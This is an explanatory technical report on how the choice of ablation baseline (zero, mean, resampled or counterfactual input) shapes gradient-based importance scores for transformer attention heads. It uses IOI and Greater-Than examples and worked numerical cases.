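# Ablation baselines in gradient estimates of attention head importance

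## What is an ablation baseline, and why does a head importance score need one?

An ablation baseline is the value a researcher substitutes for the normal output of one component of a neural network to measure how much that component matters. The component is often an attention head, one of the small units that work in parallel inside a transformer, the network design behind current language models. Even a modest model has well over a hundred heads. Some researchers rank them so they can delete the useless ones and get a smaller, faster model, which is called pruning. Others want to find the few heads that carry out a particular task, which they call a circuit. Both groups ask what would happen without a given head. The rest of the network still needs some value in place of that head's output, so the answer depends on which value the researcher chooses.

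### The residual stream and what a head adds to it

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model still widely used in interpretability research, each vector has 768 numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its output to the vector at each token position. The running total at each position is the residual stream, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes as the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. After the last layer, one more matrix turns this total into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The model then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

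Attention heads move information between token positions. At each position, a head assigns weights to the current and earlier tokens, takes a weighted average of vectors derived from them, and multiplies the average by an output matrix. Code usually performs this last step for all the heads in a layer at once, by stacking their averages and multiplying the stack by one large matrix, the output projection. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is the same as splitting the large matrix into one block per head, multiplying each head's average by its block, and adding the products. The layer's output is therefore a sum with one term per head. Each head's term, a vector at each token position, is the head output, h.

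An easy way to misapply this definition is to zero a slice of the attention layer's output in order to switch off one head. The output projection has already mixed all the heads together by that point, so the slice doesn't correspond to any single head. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.057 between head effects measured this way and those from the correct procedure on a controlled copying task. The two resulting lists of the five most important heads had no head in common.

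### Two tasks and their metrics

Measuring how much a head matters requires a metric, M, that changes when the head changes. A general choice is the loss, which training minimizes and which is high when the model assigns low probability to the actual next token. Circuit researchers usually want a narrower metric.

Their standard example is indirect object identification (IOI), a task that *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced through GPT-2 small. A typical prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", and the right continuation is "Mary". The metric is the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Parts of the model that make any name more likely raise both logits, so their effect cancels out. Across 100,000 such prompts, Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56, and the correct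 name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, still includes the task and runs it on models up to Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

Many experiments need a second prompt that differs from the first in one detail. For IOI, Nanda's *Attribution Patching* changes the second "John" to "Mary", giving "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave the bag to". The original is called the clean input and the altered version the corrupted input, though both are correct English. The right answer is now "John", so the logit difference, still "Mary" minus "John", turns negative.

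The other task, Greater-Than, comes from *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023). The model reads "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and has to supply the next two digits. Any number above 32 is valid. The metric is the total probability on valid endings minus the total on invalid ones, so it runs from −1 to 1, and GPT-2 small averages about 0.82. Hanna and colleagues make the corrupted input by replacing the last two digits of the start year with "01". A component that normally boosts endings above 32 will then boost nearly every ending, including many that are invalid for 1732.

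### Four things to put in a head's place

Let M(h) be the metric in an ordinary run. Let M(b) be the metric when a researcher overwrites one head's output with a baseline b, leaves everything before that head alone, and lets the later layers recompute. The effect of the ablation is

M(b) − M(h).

Papers differ on the order of subtraction. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) takes ablated minus intact, as does *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) when it reports signed effects. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) takes intact minus ablated, so that a drop in performance is positive. This report uses ablated minus intact. A helpful head therefore has a negative effect on a metric where higher is better, such as the logit difference, and a positive effect on the loss. The sign matters because Wang and colleagues found some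 IOI heads that push the answer towards the correct name and others that push against it.

Four baselines cover most of the work on heads.

| Name | Baseline b | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-ablation | The zero vector | What if the head were absent? |
| Mean-ablation | The head's average output over a stated reference dataset | What if the head gave its average output whatever the input? |
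| Resample ablation | The head's output on another input, drawn at random | What if the head carried no information about this input, only about some other one? |
| Counterfactual patching | The head's output on the paired input | What if the head had run on the prompt with the other name? |

Zero-ablation is the simplest to program. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, multiplies each head's output by a gate, a number that is one to leave the head unchanged and zero to remove it. But the zero vector is not inherently neutral. Suppose a head adds nearly the same vector on every input. That vector carries almost no information about the text, yet later layers trained with it always present and may depend on it as a constant. Wang and colleagues raise this concern, and they found zero-ablation noisy in practice. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) acknowledges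 that zero is arbitrary but uses it for the main experiments, then repeats them with the mean.

*Thinking Sparks!* splits a head's output into its average and its deviation from that average on the current input. Zero-ablation removes both parts, while mean-ablation removes only the deviation. If a head's output is constant, mean-ablation has no effect, but zero-ablation may do a lot of damage. Both results are correct, because mean-ablation measures the effect of the deviation and zero-ablation measures the effect of the whole output. In the pilot tests in *Thinking Sparks!*, however, the workable versions of mean-ablation often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. The main experiments returned to zero-ablation, with the caveat that a large effect shows only that the model needs the head under complete removal. Sometimes the choice makes little difference. In *Compressed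 Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), zeroing five heads of Llama-3.1-8B and setting them to their means did similar damage.

A description of mean-ablation is also incomplete unless it names the dataset used for the average, because the dataset determines what information survives the ablation. Every IOI prompt repeats a name, so an average over IOI prompts preserves the fact that some name occurs twice, which is a large part of what the model needs to solve the task. Wang and colleagues instead averaged over prompts with three unrelated names. They computed a separate mean for each sentence template, so that the grammatical role of each position stayed intact.

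An average can be a vector that the head never produces on any real text. Resample ablation avoids this by using a genuine output from a random input, but that output brings along information about the wrong text. Li and Janson distinguish two kinds of harm here. Deletion is the loss of what the head knew about the input. Spoofing is the arrival of something misleading, either because the model now treats the input as a different one or because the new signal contradicts everything else in the residual stream and the computation goes somewhere it never went in training. Zero, mean and resample ablation all delete completely, since none of these baselines depends on the current input. Where their effects on the loss differ, the difference is a matter of spoofing. Because a resampled baseline is random, the experimenter also has to average the effect over several draws. (Usage varies. Heimersheim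 and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, apply the name "resample ablation" to patching from a corrupted twin as well. Below it means a random draw only.)

Counterfactual patching is deliberately the narrowest of the four. Heimersheim and Nanda give the pair "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Swapping head outputs between these runs exposes the heads that deal with which leader it is, but not those that register that the answer should be a country, because they give the same output on both prompts. Similarly, in IOI, swapping the roles of John and Mary doesn't affect whatever part of the model detects that a name occurs twice, whereas using three different new names disrupts that part too. Mueller and colleagues say that the counterfactual input largely defines the task. Li and Janson object that someone has to construct good pairs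 by hand, since the two prompts must share nearly all their tokens, and that broader behaviours may have no suitable pair.

Patching can insert a head's corrupted output into the clean run to see what breaks, or its clean output into the corrupted run to see what recovers. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that these two directions are not symmetric. If either of two heads is enough to produce the right answer, corrupting one in the clean run leaves the answer intact, but restoring one in the corrupted run recovers it. The formula M(b) − M(h) fits both directions as long as h is the head's output in the run being modified.

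### Scoring every head at once

Exact ablation requires a separate model run for every head. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, put the number of runs per prompt at layers times heads per layer, which is 12 × 12 = 144 for GPT-2 small and 32 × 32 = 1,024 for Llama-3.1-8B. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, patched every head of GPT-2 small and averaged over 500 prompts, which took 72,000 patched runs for a single version of the experiment. The same design on Llama-3.1-8B would take 512,000. Testing each token position separately multiplies the number of runs by the length of the prompt. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, consider an exhaustive sweep of the largest models potentially prohibitive.

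Calculus offers a shortcut. The gradient of M with respect to h, written ∇M(h), lists how fast the metric changes as each number in the head output changes by a little. If the metric kept changing at that rate all the way from h to b, the effect of the ablation would be

M(b) − M(h) ≈ (b − h) · ∇M(h),

where the dot means: multiply matching entries and add up the products, over all token positions. This is the first-order Taylor estimate. When b comes from another run, the procedure is attribution patching. The state of the model at which one computes the gradient is the linearization point, here the unmodified run. Real models bend between h and b, and the part of the true effect that the straight line misses is the curvature error. Nanda expects the approximation to be decent for something as small as one head's output and poor for the whole residual stream, and recommends it for finding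 candidates that exact patching can then confirm.

Attribution patching saves computation because a single backward pass can calculate the derivative of M with respect to every head output in the model. A backward pass works from the output back to the input, and training uses it to calculate the derivative of one number with respect to every weight. Attribution patching therefore takes two forward passes (one for h, one for b) and one backward pass, however many heads there are. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, by Syed, Rager and Conmy, uses the same three passes to score the connections between components. A backward pass takes roughly as much computation as two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to about four forward passes, compared with 1,024 for exact ablation of each head in Llama-3.1-8B. Nanda estimates a speed-up of about 30,000 times for GPT-2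 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small, when every head gets a separate score at every position of a 100-token prompt.

The formula still includes the baseline, so the estimate can change even when the gradient doesn't. For example, a made-up head might output two numbers, h = (2, 1), in a model where the gradient of the logit difference is (0.5, −1). With the zero vector as baseline, the estimate is (−2)(0.5) + (−1)(−1) = 0, and the head looks irrelevant. If the head's mean output is (2, 0), the estimate for mean-ablation is +1, and the head looks harmful. If its output on the corrupted prompt is (0, 1), the estimate with that baseline is −1, and the head looks useful.

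But many importance scores don't state b explicitly. One common score multiplies each head's output by its gradient, and another is the derivative of the metric with respect to the head's gate. The Taylor formula gives output times gradient, apart from the sign, when b is the zero vector. Anyone who ranks heads by this product is therefore estimating the effect of zero-ablation, even if they didn't mean to choose it, and all the doubts about using zero apply. Some papers do state the baseline, and *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) specifies a zero head output for one of its gradient methods.

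## Why does the gradient at a head mask of one estimate zero-ablation?

A gate-gradient score is the derivative of the metric with respect to a head's gate in the unmodified model, where every gate equals one. The score involves a baseline only when a researcher uses it to predict the effect of removing the head. That baseline is zero because setting the gate to zero replaces the head's output with the zero vector.

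### From the gate to the zero vector

Multiplying one head's output h by a gate x, while leaving the rest of the model unchanged, makes the metric a function of x alone, M(xh). Changing x from 1 to 0 takes the metric from M(h), its value on the ordinary run, to M(0), its value with that head zero-ablated.

Suppose the gate rises from x by a tiny amount ε. Every number in the head's output goes up by ε times its original value in h, and the metric changes by each of those increases times the matching entry of the gradient. Adding up over all entries and dividing by ε gives the chain rule:

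d/dx M(xh) = h · ∇M(xh).

At x = 1 the gradient on the right is the one from the ordinary run, ∇M(h), or g for short. The gate-gradient score is therefore h · g. To estimate the effect of removing the head, draw a straight line with this slope through the point x = 1 and read off its height at x = 0. The gate has moved by −1, so

M(0) − M(h) ≈ −h · g.

This is the Taylor estimate with b = 0.

The score h · g depends on the zero baseline even when it is used only as a measure of sensitivity and never extrapolated to a gate value of zero. This is because turning the gate down by 1% moves the head's output 1% of the way towards the zero vector. A gate that moved the output towards its mean would have a different derivative at the same point.

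An ordinary forward and backward pass supplies both h and g, so the code doesn't need an explicit gate. The result is the same whether the gate sits before or after the output projection. If z is the head's weighted average and W is its block of the output matrix, then h = Wz, the gradient with respect to z is Wᵀg, and z · Wᵀg equals h · g. The gate's gradient sums this product over token positions, so a positive contribution at one position can cancel a negative one at another.

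### The head score and its ancestors

The version for attention heads comes from Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*. They put a mask variable ξ on every head and define masking as replacing the head's output with zeros. Their importance score is the expected absolute derivative of the loss L with respect to the mask, which they expand by the chain rule:

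I = E |∂L/∂ξ| = E |h · ∂L/∂h|.

E averages over a set of texts. Michel and colleagues present the score as the model's expected sensitivity to the mask and don't discuss other baselines. But their mask only takes the values zero and one, so the derivative estimates the effect of changing the mask from one to zero.

They used the score to prune a translation model and BERT, a 2018 Google model that they had trained further to predict whether one sentence follows from another. They removed the lowest-scoring heads first, 10% of the total at a time, and could remove 20% of the heads in the translation model and 40% in BERT with no noticeable loss of performance.

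Michel and colleagues describe their score as equivalent to an earlier one by Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*. Convolutional networks process images, and their counterpart to a head is the feature map, a grid of numbers that records where one visual pattern appears. Molchanov and colleagues do name the baseline. They write the quantity they want as the cost with the feature map's output at zero minus the cost with it intact, expand this to first order, and arrive at the absolute value of output times gradient. Their text describes the expansion as being "near" zero, but the gradient in the formula is the one at the actual output, which is what backpropagation supplies. (Gradients from other points on the way to zero are a separate option.)

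Molchanov and colleagues' formula matches Michel and colleagues' except that it also divides by the number of entries in the feature map. Feature maps in the same layer have the same size, so normalising each layer's scores, as both papers recommend, removes this factor.

Molchanov and colleagues also give the remainder that they leave out, which is half the squared output times the second derivative at some point between the output and zero. They neglect it mainly because computing it takes a lot of work, and partly because they expect it to be smaller in networks with ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Transformers often use smoother units and contain softmax and normalisation steps, so the second reason doesn't apply well to attention heads.

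The derivation dates back to the late 1980s. In *Skeletonization*, Mozer and Smolensky attached a coefficient to each unit of a small network and defined the unit's relevance as the error without it minus the error with it. They approximated this by the negative of the error's derivative with respect to the coefficient, evaluated at one. As they state, this assumes that the slope at one holds approximately all the way to zero. In one test, a network had four inputs and needed only the first. That input's measured relevance was 5.36, but the estimate was 0.46. The other three inputs were near zero on both measures, so the estimate identified the right input but greatly underestimated its effect.

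Mozer and Smolensky also note that a unit with nearly constant activity could be replaced by a bias, a fixed number added to the input of the next layer. Their relevance measure doesn't account for this, so a constant unit can score as relevant, just as a constant head can under zero-ablation.

### What the absolute value changes

Michel and colleagues found the absolute value "crucial" because, without it, large positive and large negative derivatives from different texts cancel out in the average. *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025) uses the same score for pruning and gives the same reason for taking the absolute value.

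Suppose h · g for one head is +3 on one text and −3 on another, and for a second head it is +1 on both. The signed averages are 0 and 1, so the second head looks more important. The averages of the absolute values are 3 and 1, so the first head looks more important. The signed average, with its sign flipped, estimates how much zero-ablation changes the average loss, while the average of the absolute values estimates how much zero-ablation typically changes the loss on a single text, in either direction.

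Training tends to make the signed version useless, even though someone who wants a smaller model with a low average loss would seem to need it.

Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss. If it reaches a stationary point, no small change to any weight alters that average to first order. One possible change is to multiply every entry of a head's output block W by the same number x. Since h = Wz, this multiplies the head's output by x on every input, exactly as a gate does. The derivative of the average loss with respect to the gate is therefore a sum over the entries of W, each multiplied by the slope of the average loss for that entry. At a stationary point all those slopes are zero, and so

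E[h · g] = 0

for every head, whether or not the model needs it.

Removing a head may greatly increase the loss even when the gradient at a mask of one is zero. Suppose the average loss is 2 + 3(1 − x)², where x is the head's mask value. At x = 1 the loss is 2 and the slope is zero, so the first-order estimate of the effect of removal is zero. But the loss at x = 0 is 5. The estimate misses the entire increase of 3 because it ignores curvature.

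Molchanov and colleagues similarly say of their own score that, after enough training, the gradient tends to zero and the product of output and gradient averages to zero. For this reason, Optimal Brain Damage, a 1990 pruning method by LeCun and colleagues, drops the first-order term and uses the second-order one. Molchanov and colleagues keep the first-order term but take its absolute value, because the product still varies from example to example. If the product is normally distributed around zero with standard deviation σ, its average absolute value is σ√(2/π), or about 0.8σ.

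Their explanation is slightly loose. If the gradient with respect to the output really went to zero on every example, the absolute score would vanish too. What vanishes at a stationary point is the average gradient with respect to the weights, and the gradients on individual examples can stay large as long as they balance. They also call the absolute average proportional to the variance, when by their own formula it is proportional to the standard deviation. The conclusion survives both corrections, but it changes what the score means. For a fully trained model, the absolute gate gradient measures how strongly individual texts favour a stronger or weaker head before those preferences cancel. That this should track the damage from removing the head is an empirical claim, and Molchanov and colleagues present it as one. (Averaging the squares instead of the absolute values gives a Fisher score,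 a second-order relative.)

*Entropy Meets Importance* gives a more formal defence with an upper bound on how much the loss rises when heads are masked. The bound has a first-order term, which removing the lowest-scoring heads minimises, and a quadratic term that depends on the size of the output matrix and the activations. The paper calls the first-order term dominant. That is safe when a gate moves from 1 to 0.99, but pruning moves it from 1 to 0, and the quadratic term need not be small over a step that large.

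Evidence that doesn't depend on gradients also favours the absolute value. Molchanov and colleagues measured the actual change in loss from removing each of the 4,224 feature maps in VGG-16, an image classifier, and then pruned the network in order of those changes. Ranking by the absolute change preserved more accuracy than ranking by the signed change. The signed ranking first removes the feature maps whose individual removal lowers the loss, and Molchanov and colleagues think the large changes this causes accumulate and make the network unstable.

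Something similar may explain an odd result in Michel and colleagues' paper, where pruning by the gradient score worked better than pruning by the measured effect of removing each head separately. The measured effects were changes in accuracy or in BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality. Of the 96 self-attention heads in the translation model's encoder, only eight changed BLEU significantly when removed, and four of those removals raised it. Pruning in order of these changes starts with the heads whose removal happens to help. Michel and colleagues don't test this explanation. Their result is evidence that the score is good for pruning, but not that it accurately estimates the measured effects, since the two gave different orders.

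### When the signed average is informative

The cancellation depends on conditions that real models only partly meet.

Weight decay is a common one. It adds a penalty to the training loss, typically λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights, where λ is a small constant. Training then settles where the pull of the loss and the pull of the penalty cancel, so the slope of the average loss for each weight is −λ times that weight. Substituting this into the sum for the gate gives

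E[h · g] = −λ‖W‖²,

where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared entries of the head's output block. The estimated effect of removing the head is then +λ‖W‖². Every head looks at least slightly helpful, and the signed score ranks heads by the size of their output weights. That isn't much of an improvement on a score of zero, since nobody needs a backward pass to add up squared weights.

Training may also stop before it reaches a stationary point, as often happens when the computing budget runs out. The signed average then reflects whether further training would have made the head's output larger or smaller. It still doesn't measure what the model would lose without the head. The same caution applies to text the model wasn't trained on, where the average need not be exactly zero either. Michel and colleagues, for example, computed the scores for their translation model on test sets from earlier years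 of a translation competition.

Circuit research departs furthest from these conditions. At a stationary point, a head's signed average is zero only over the training text as a whole. If one text in a thousand resembles an IOI prompt, the average could be +0.999 on those texts and −0.001 on all the others, and still be zero overall. The metric is also usually different from the training loss, and stationarity of the loss does not constrain the difference between the logits of "Mary" and "John". Signed averages are therefore meaningful for IOI. They are also necessary, because absolute values would not distinguish heads that favour the correct name from heads that work against it.

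Taking the absolute value doesn't help when the gradient is close to zero on each example, as it can be in a well-trained model. Mozer and Smolensky trained a network in which one unit handled a general rule, covering fifteen of the sixteen possible inputs, and another handled the single exception. With squared error as the metric, the estimated relevance was 0.029 for the rule unit and 0.033 for the exception unit, which ranks them in the wrong order. The network had learned the exception last, so the errors on the other fifteen inputs were already close to zero, and the gradient of a squared error shrinks along with the error. When Mozer and Smolensky used the absolute error to score relevance instead, the estimates became 1.49 and 0.17. The usual language-model loss has the same weakness on tokens that the model already predicts with near certainty, because its gradient with respect to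 the logits is the predicted probabilities minus the one-hot vector for the correct token, which is close to zero for those tokens.

### Normalising by layer

Michel and colleagues then divide each head's score by the square root of the sum of the squared scores in its layer, a step they take from Molchanov and colleagues.

Normalisation made a large difference in VGG-16. Molchanov and colleagues compared their gradient score with the measured absolute effects by rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation averaged 0.73 within single layers but was only 0.14 across all layers, because the raw score ranked the early layers too high. Normalisation raised the correlation across all layers to 0.73. For AlexNet, another image classifier, it rose from 0.11 to 0.55 on the ImageNet dataset.

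The large improvement from normalising scores within each layer is awkward for the view that the raw score estimates an ablation effect. True effects are all changes in the same loss, so they are already comparable across layers, and normalising accurate estimates could only lose information. The improvement therefore suggests that the size of the error varied from layer to layer. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (Molchanov et al.) later reported first- and second-order variants that scale consistently across layers, with a correlation above 93% between their scores and a reliable estimate of true importance, so not every Taylor score has this problem.

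Normalising also removes differences in scale between layers. If the two heads in one layer score 0.3 and 0.4, and the two in another score 0.003 and 0.004, both pairs become 0.6 and 0.8. The normalised score measures a head's importance relative to the others in its layer and no longer estimates a change in loss. For some purposes, a relative score is better for ranking heads. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) uses a different kind of score, based on how strongly each head writes in a chosen direction, and standardises it within each layer. Vectors in the residual stream grow with depth, so without this step the ranking would mostly sort heads by layer.

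### Attention attribution

Nanda describes attention attribution, a variant for finding circuits that needs no corrupted prompt. It multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the metric with respect to that weight, taking both from the clean run. This gives each head a score for every pair of positions. Nanda calls it a linear approximation to zero-ablation, in which a pattern of zeros replaces the corrupted run.

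Attention attribution is closely related to the gate-gradient score. With the vectors at the source positions held fixed, a head's output is a sum of those vectors weighted by attention. Multiplying each attention weight by its gradient and summing over all pairs of positions therefore gives h · g again. Attention attribution thus breaks the gate-gradient score down into connections between tokens. If a head attends heavily to an irrelevant token, that connection still gets a low score because its gradient is small.

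The sign is a convention. A reader of Nanda's post on the Alignment Forum pointed out that an estimate of zero-ablation should have a minus sign. Nanda agreed with the description but preferred to keep scores positive for the parts of the model that help.

Sorting heads on IOI by their largest absolute attribution recovered many of the heads already known to matter. Nanda still calls the technique "pretty janky" because it gives up the controlled comparison between two prompts. He notes that it also seems to pick up connections that help detect that the next token should be a name, or that the prompt is an IOI task. This is because zero-ablation also removes the signals that the clean and corrupted prompts share, whereas counterfactual patching leaves them in place.

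Another problem with zero is that its effect depends on where the model's biases are stored. In GPT-2, each vector that a head averages includes a fixed bias. Because the attention weights at each position add up to one, this bias contributes the same vector, c, to the head's output at every position of every prompt. Nanda's software library, TransformerLens, automatically moves c out of the head and into the layer's shared bias. This doesn't change the model's predictions, but the head's output becomes h − c and its gate-gradient score becomes (h − c) · g. Zero-ablation also changes, because it deletes c in the original version but leaves it in place in the TransformerLens version. Two researchers who set the same head to zero in the same model, on the same prompts, can therefore get different results.

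## How does the score change when the baseline is a mean or a corrupted input?

Changing the baseline doesn't require a new gradient. Let g again be the gradient of the metric with respect to a head's output h, taken on the clean run. For any baseline b, the first-order estimate of the ablation effect is

M(b) − M(h) ≈ (b − h) · g.

Only the difference b − h changes from one baseline to the next.

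| Baseline b | Estimated effect | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| The zero vector | −h · g | None |
| The head's mean output, m | (m − h) · g | One pass over a reference dataset, reusable for every prompt |
| The head's output on the corrupted input, h′ | (h′ − h) · g | One forward pass per corrupted input |

The estimate for the zero vector is the gate-gradient score with its sign flipped. The estimate for the corrupted input is attribution patching as Syed and colleagues define it, with corrupted values going into the clean run, a direction called noising. Nanda's original formula puts clean values into the corrupted run, so h is the corrupted output, b is the clean one, and g is the gradient on the corrupted run. If the gradient differs between the two prompts, a head can get a large score in one direction and a small score in the other.

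A reader can't tell from the name "attribution patching" which baseline a paper uses. *Conditional Co-Ablation* credits Syed and colleagues for a method it abbreviates to AtP, but computes it as gradient times activation, which makes the baseline zero. In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026), attribution patching estimates the effect of replacing an activation in a corrupted run with its mean over clean runs. That paper also zero-ablates sets of heads on clean prompts, and warns that the two procedures test different interventions. The safest way to identify the baseline is to check what the formula or code subtracts from h.

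If the scores keep their signs, resample ablation gives the same estimate on average as mean ablation. Each random draw gives an estimate (b − h) · g, which is linear in b, so averaging over the draws replaces b with its mean, m. Taking the absolute value of each estimate before averaging breaks this equality. A head whose output on the current text equals its mean scores zero under mean ablation, but the individual draws can still differ from h and give it a positive score.

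All these estimates are zero when g is zero, whatever the baseline. Syed and colleagues point out that this rules out a popular metric, the KL divergence between the modified model's predictions and the original model's. KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are and can't be negative. On the clean run the two sets of predictions are identical, so the divergence is at its minimum of zero and its gradient is also zero. Syed and colleagues use task metrics such as the logit difference instead.

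### The difference between zero and the mean

Subtracting the mean-ablation estimate from the zero-ablation estimate leaves

−h · g − (m − h) · g = −m · g.

The zero-ablation and mean-ablation scores differ by the estimated effect of deleting the head's mean output, which only zero-ablation removes. If a head writes nearly the same large vector on every input, and that vector points along the gradient g, its score is high under zero-ablation and close to zero under mean-ablation. A constant vector at right angles to g adds nothing to the score, however large it is.

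The constant can also cancel out a head's effect in the score. If (h − m) · g is +1 on some text and m · g is −1, the gate-gradient score is their sum, zero, even though replacing the output with its mean would change the metric by about −1.

### The signed average is a covariance

Averaging the signed mean-ablation estimate over the same data that define m gives a simple expression. Since m is the average of h,

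E[(m − h) · g] = E[h] · E[g] − E[h · g] = −Σ Cov(hᵢ, gᵢ).

The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. It is positive when they tend to be high together. The sum is over every entry i of the head's output, and over every token position if each position has its own mean.

For a metric where higher is better, gᵢ is positive on inputs where slightly increasing entry i would help. To first order, mean-ablating a head hurts on average only if the head tends to write more of an entry on the inputs where more of it helps. Even if a head's output varies widely, its covariance with the gradient is zero when the two are independent, because its helpful and harmful contributions cancel.

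A common justification for using the mean is that it can be the best constant to put in place of a head's output h, in that it keeps the model's output closest to the original in squared distance. Li and Janson show that this holds if the rest of the model is linear in h and the slope doesn't depend on h. But such a slope has no covariance with h. By the result above, the average signed effect of mean-ablation is then exactly zero, even if the effects on individual inputs are large, so a signed average can detect a head only when those conditions fail.

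Li and Janson think they usually do fail, and that the mean can then be an arbitrarily poor substitute. Their alternative, optimal ablation, starts from the mean and uses gradient descent to find the constant that damages the model's predictions least. The first-order formula can take that constant as its baseline b, but can't be used to find it. If the average gradient of the loss isn't zero, the estimated loss falls without limit as b moves against that gradient, so no finite b minimizes it.

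With the training loss as the metric, the signed score is still zero at a stationary point of training if the baseline m is one mean vector used at every position. E[h · g] is zero there for every head. Each GPT-2 attention layer also adds a trainable bias to its output at every position. The slope of the average loss with respect to this bias is the average of g summed over positions, so training drives that to zero as well, and both terms of the covariance vanish. The absolute value is therefore as necessary here as it was for the gate gradient, unless the metric or the texts differ from those used in training.

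Often the mean comes from one dataset and the scores from another. Then the average picks up an extra term:

E[(m − h) · g] = −Σ Cov(hᵢ, gᵢ) + (m − m̃) · E[g],

where m̃ is the head's mean over the texts being scored. A head can have exactly the same output on every prompt in the task, and so a covariance of zero, but still get a large score because it behaves differently in the reference data.

### A gate that closes on the mean

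Someone with existing code for head masks can change the baseline without abandoning the gate. The ordinary gate replaces h with xh. The re-centred gate replaces it with

m + x(h − m).

This equals h at x = 1, so the model runs as usual, and it equals m at x = 0. The derivative of the metric with respect to x at x = 1 is (h − m) · g, which is the mean-ablation estimate with its sign flipped.

Replacing m with h′ gives a gate whose derivative is attribution patching, and replacing it with the zero vector gives the ordinary gate. The main experiments in *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) replace components with their values from another input. A variant uses zeros instead, so the gate only multiplies each component by a number. Gradient-based methods that did well in the main experiments did much worse with zeros.

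### Why zero isn't neutral

A head's gate-gradient score changes when TransformerLens moves a constant out of the head, and the same edit works with any constant.

Take a trained model and subtract a fixed vector c from one head's output at every position. Then add c to the bias of the same attention layer. The layer's total output is the same as before, so neither the predictions nor g change, but the head's gate-gradient score becomes

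(h − c) · g = h · g − c · g.

On any prompt where g isn't zero, a suitable c can give the head any score. Setting c = m turns the gate-gradient score into the mean-ablation score.

The score does not change with the other two baselines. The head's mean becomes m − c and its output on the corrupted input becomes h′ − c, so c cancels in both differences: (m − c) − (h − c) = m − h and (h′ − c) − (h − c) = h′ − h. Li and Janson's optimal constant also shifts by c, so its score stays the same too.

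In TransformerLens, c comes from the head's value bias, the fixed part of the vectors that the head averages. The library's documentation page *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* gives the rule for moving it, which is to multiply each head's value bias by that head's output matrix, add the results to the layer's output bias, and drop the value biases. The page says it doesn't matter which head a bias is associated with, and the developers' notes, *further comments*, state that a head's value bias "has nothing to do with the head". Both statements are true of the model's predictions, but moving the bias changes the gate-gradient score.

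Whether the value biases are moved now depends on how a researcher loads the model. The library's older loader moved them automatically. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) announced a new loader in April 2026 that keeps the published weights as they are. Calling enable_compatibility_mode restores the old processing. The announcement doesn't include moving value biases among the three processing steps that no longer happen by default, but the TransformerLens migration guide lists it among the steps the function restores. A researcher who upgrades the library, changes only the loading line and reruns the same script may therefore get different gate-gradient scores for GPT-2 on the same prompts. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* describes the option as "Same numerics, fewer parameters", which is true of the intact model but not once someone sets a head to zero.

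Like value biases, the learned bias in LayerNorm adds a constant to a head's output. LayerNorm rescales each residual stream vector and adds this bias before the head reads the result. The bias then passes through the head's value matrix to the output. Heads in GPT-Neo, a family of open models, therefore add a constant to their output even though they have no value biases. When TransformerLens processes such a model, it creates value biases to hold the LayerNorm contribution, then moves them into the output bias.

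Another default step in the old processing subtracts the average of the entries in each head's output h (768 in GPT-2 small) from every entry. This changes h but doesn't affect any score. LayerNorm removes that average anyway before any later component reads the stream, so the metric doesn't depend on it, g has no component in that direction, and h · g stays the same.

Zero-ablation still measures the effect of deleting a head's weights, including its value bias, from a particular model file. But the result depends on how that file stores the model, so another file that computes the same function can give a different result.

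### Three heads in three different orders

An example shows how much the ranking of heads can depend on the baseline. It uses three made-up heads, each with a two-number output, and the John-and-Mary pair of IOI prompts. On both prompts, the metric is "Mary" minus "John" and the gradient for every head is g = (0.5, 1). Each prompt is the corrupted input for the other, and the means come from a wider set of reference texts.

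| Head | Outputs on the two prompts | Reference mean |
|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 0.1) and (4, −0.1) | (4, 0) |
| B | (0, 1) and (0, −1) | (0, 0) |
| C | (3, 0) and (3, 0) | (1.4, 0) |

Head A's output is almost the same on all texts. Head B's output depends entirely on which name occurs twice. Head C's output is the same on both prompts but usually smaller on other texts, as it might be if the head responded to this type of sentence.

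The score is |(b − h) · g| averaged over the two prompts. For head A with the zero baseline, h · g is 4 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 2.1 on one prompt and 1.9 on the other, so the score is 2.0. With the mean baseline, the 4s cancel and the score is 0.1. The corrupted output differs from the clean one by 0.2 in the second entry, so the score with the corrupted baseline is 0.2.

| Head | Zero | Mean | Counterfactual |
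|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| C | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Order | A, C, B | B, C, A | B, A, C |

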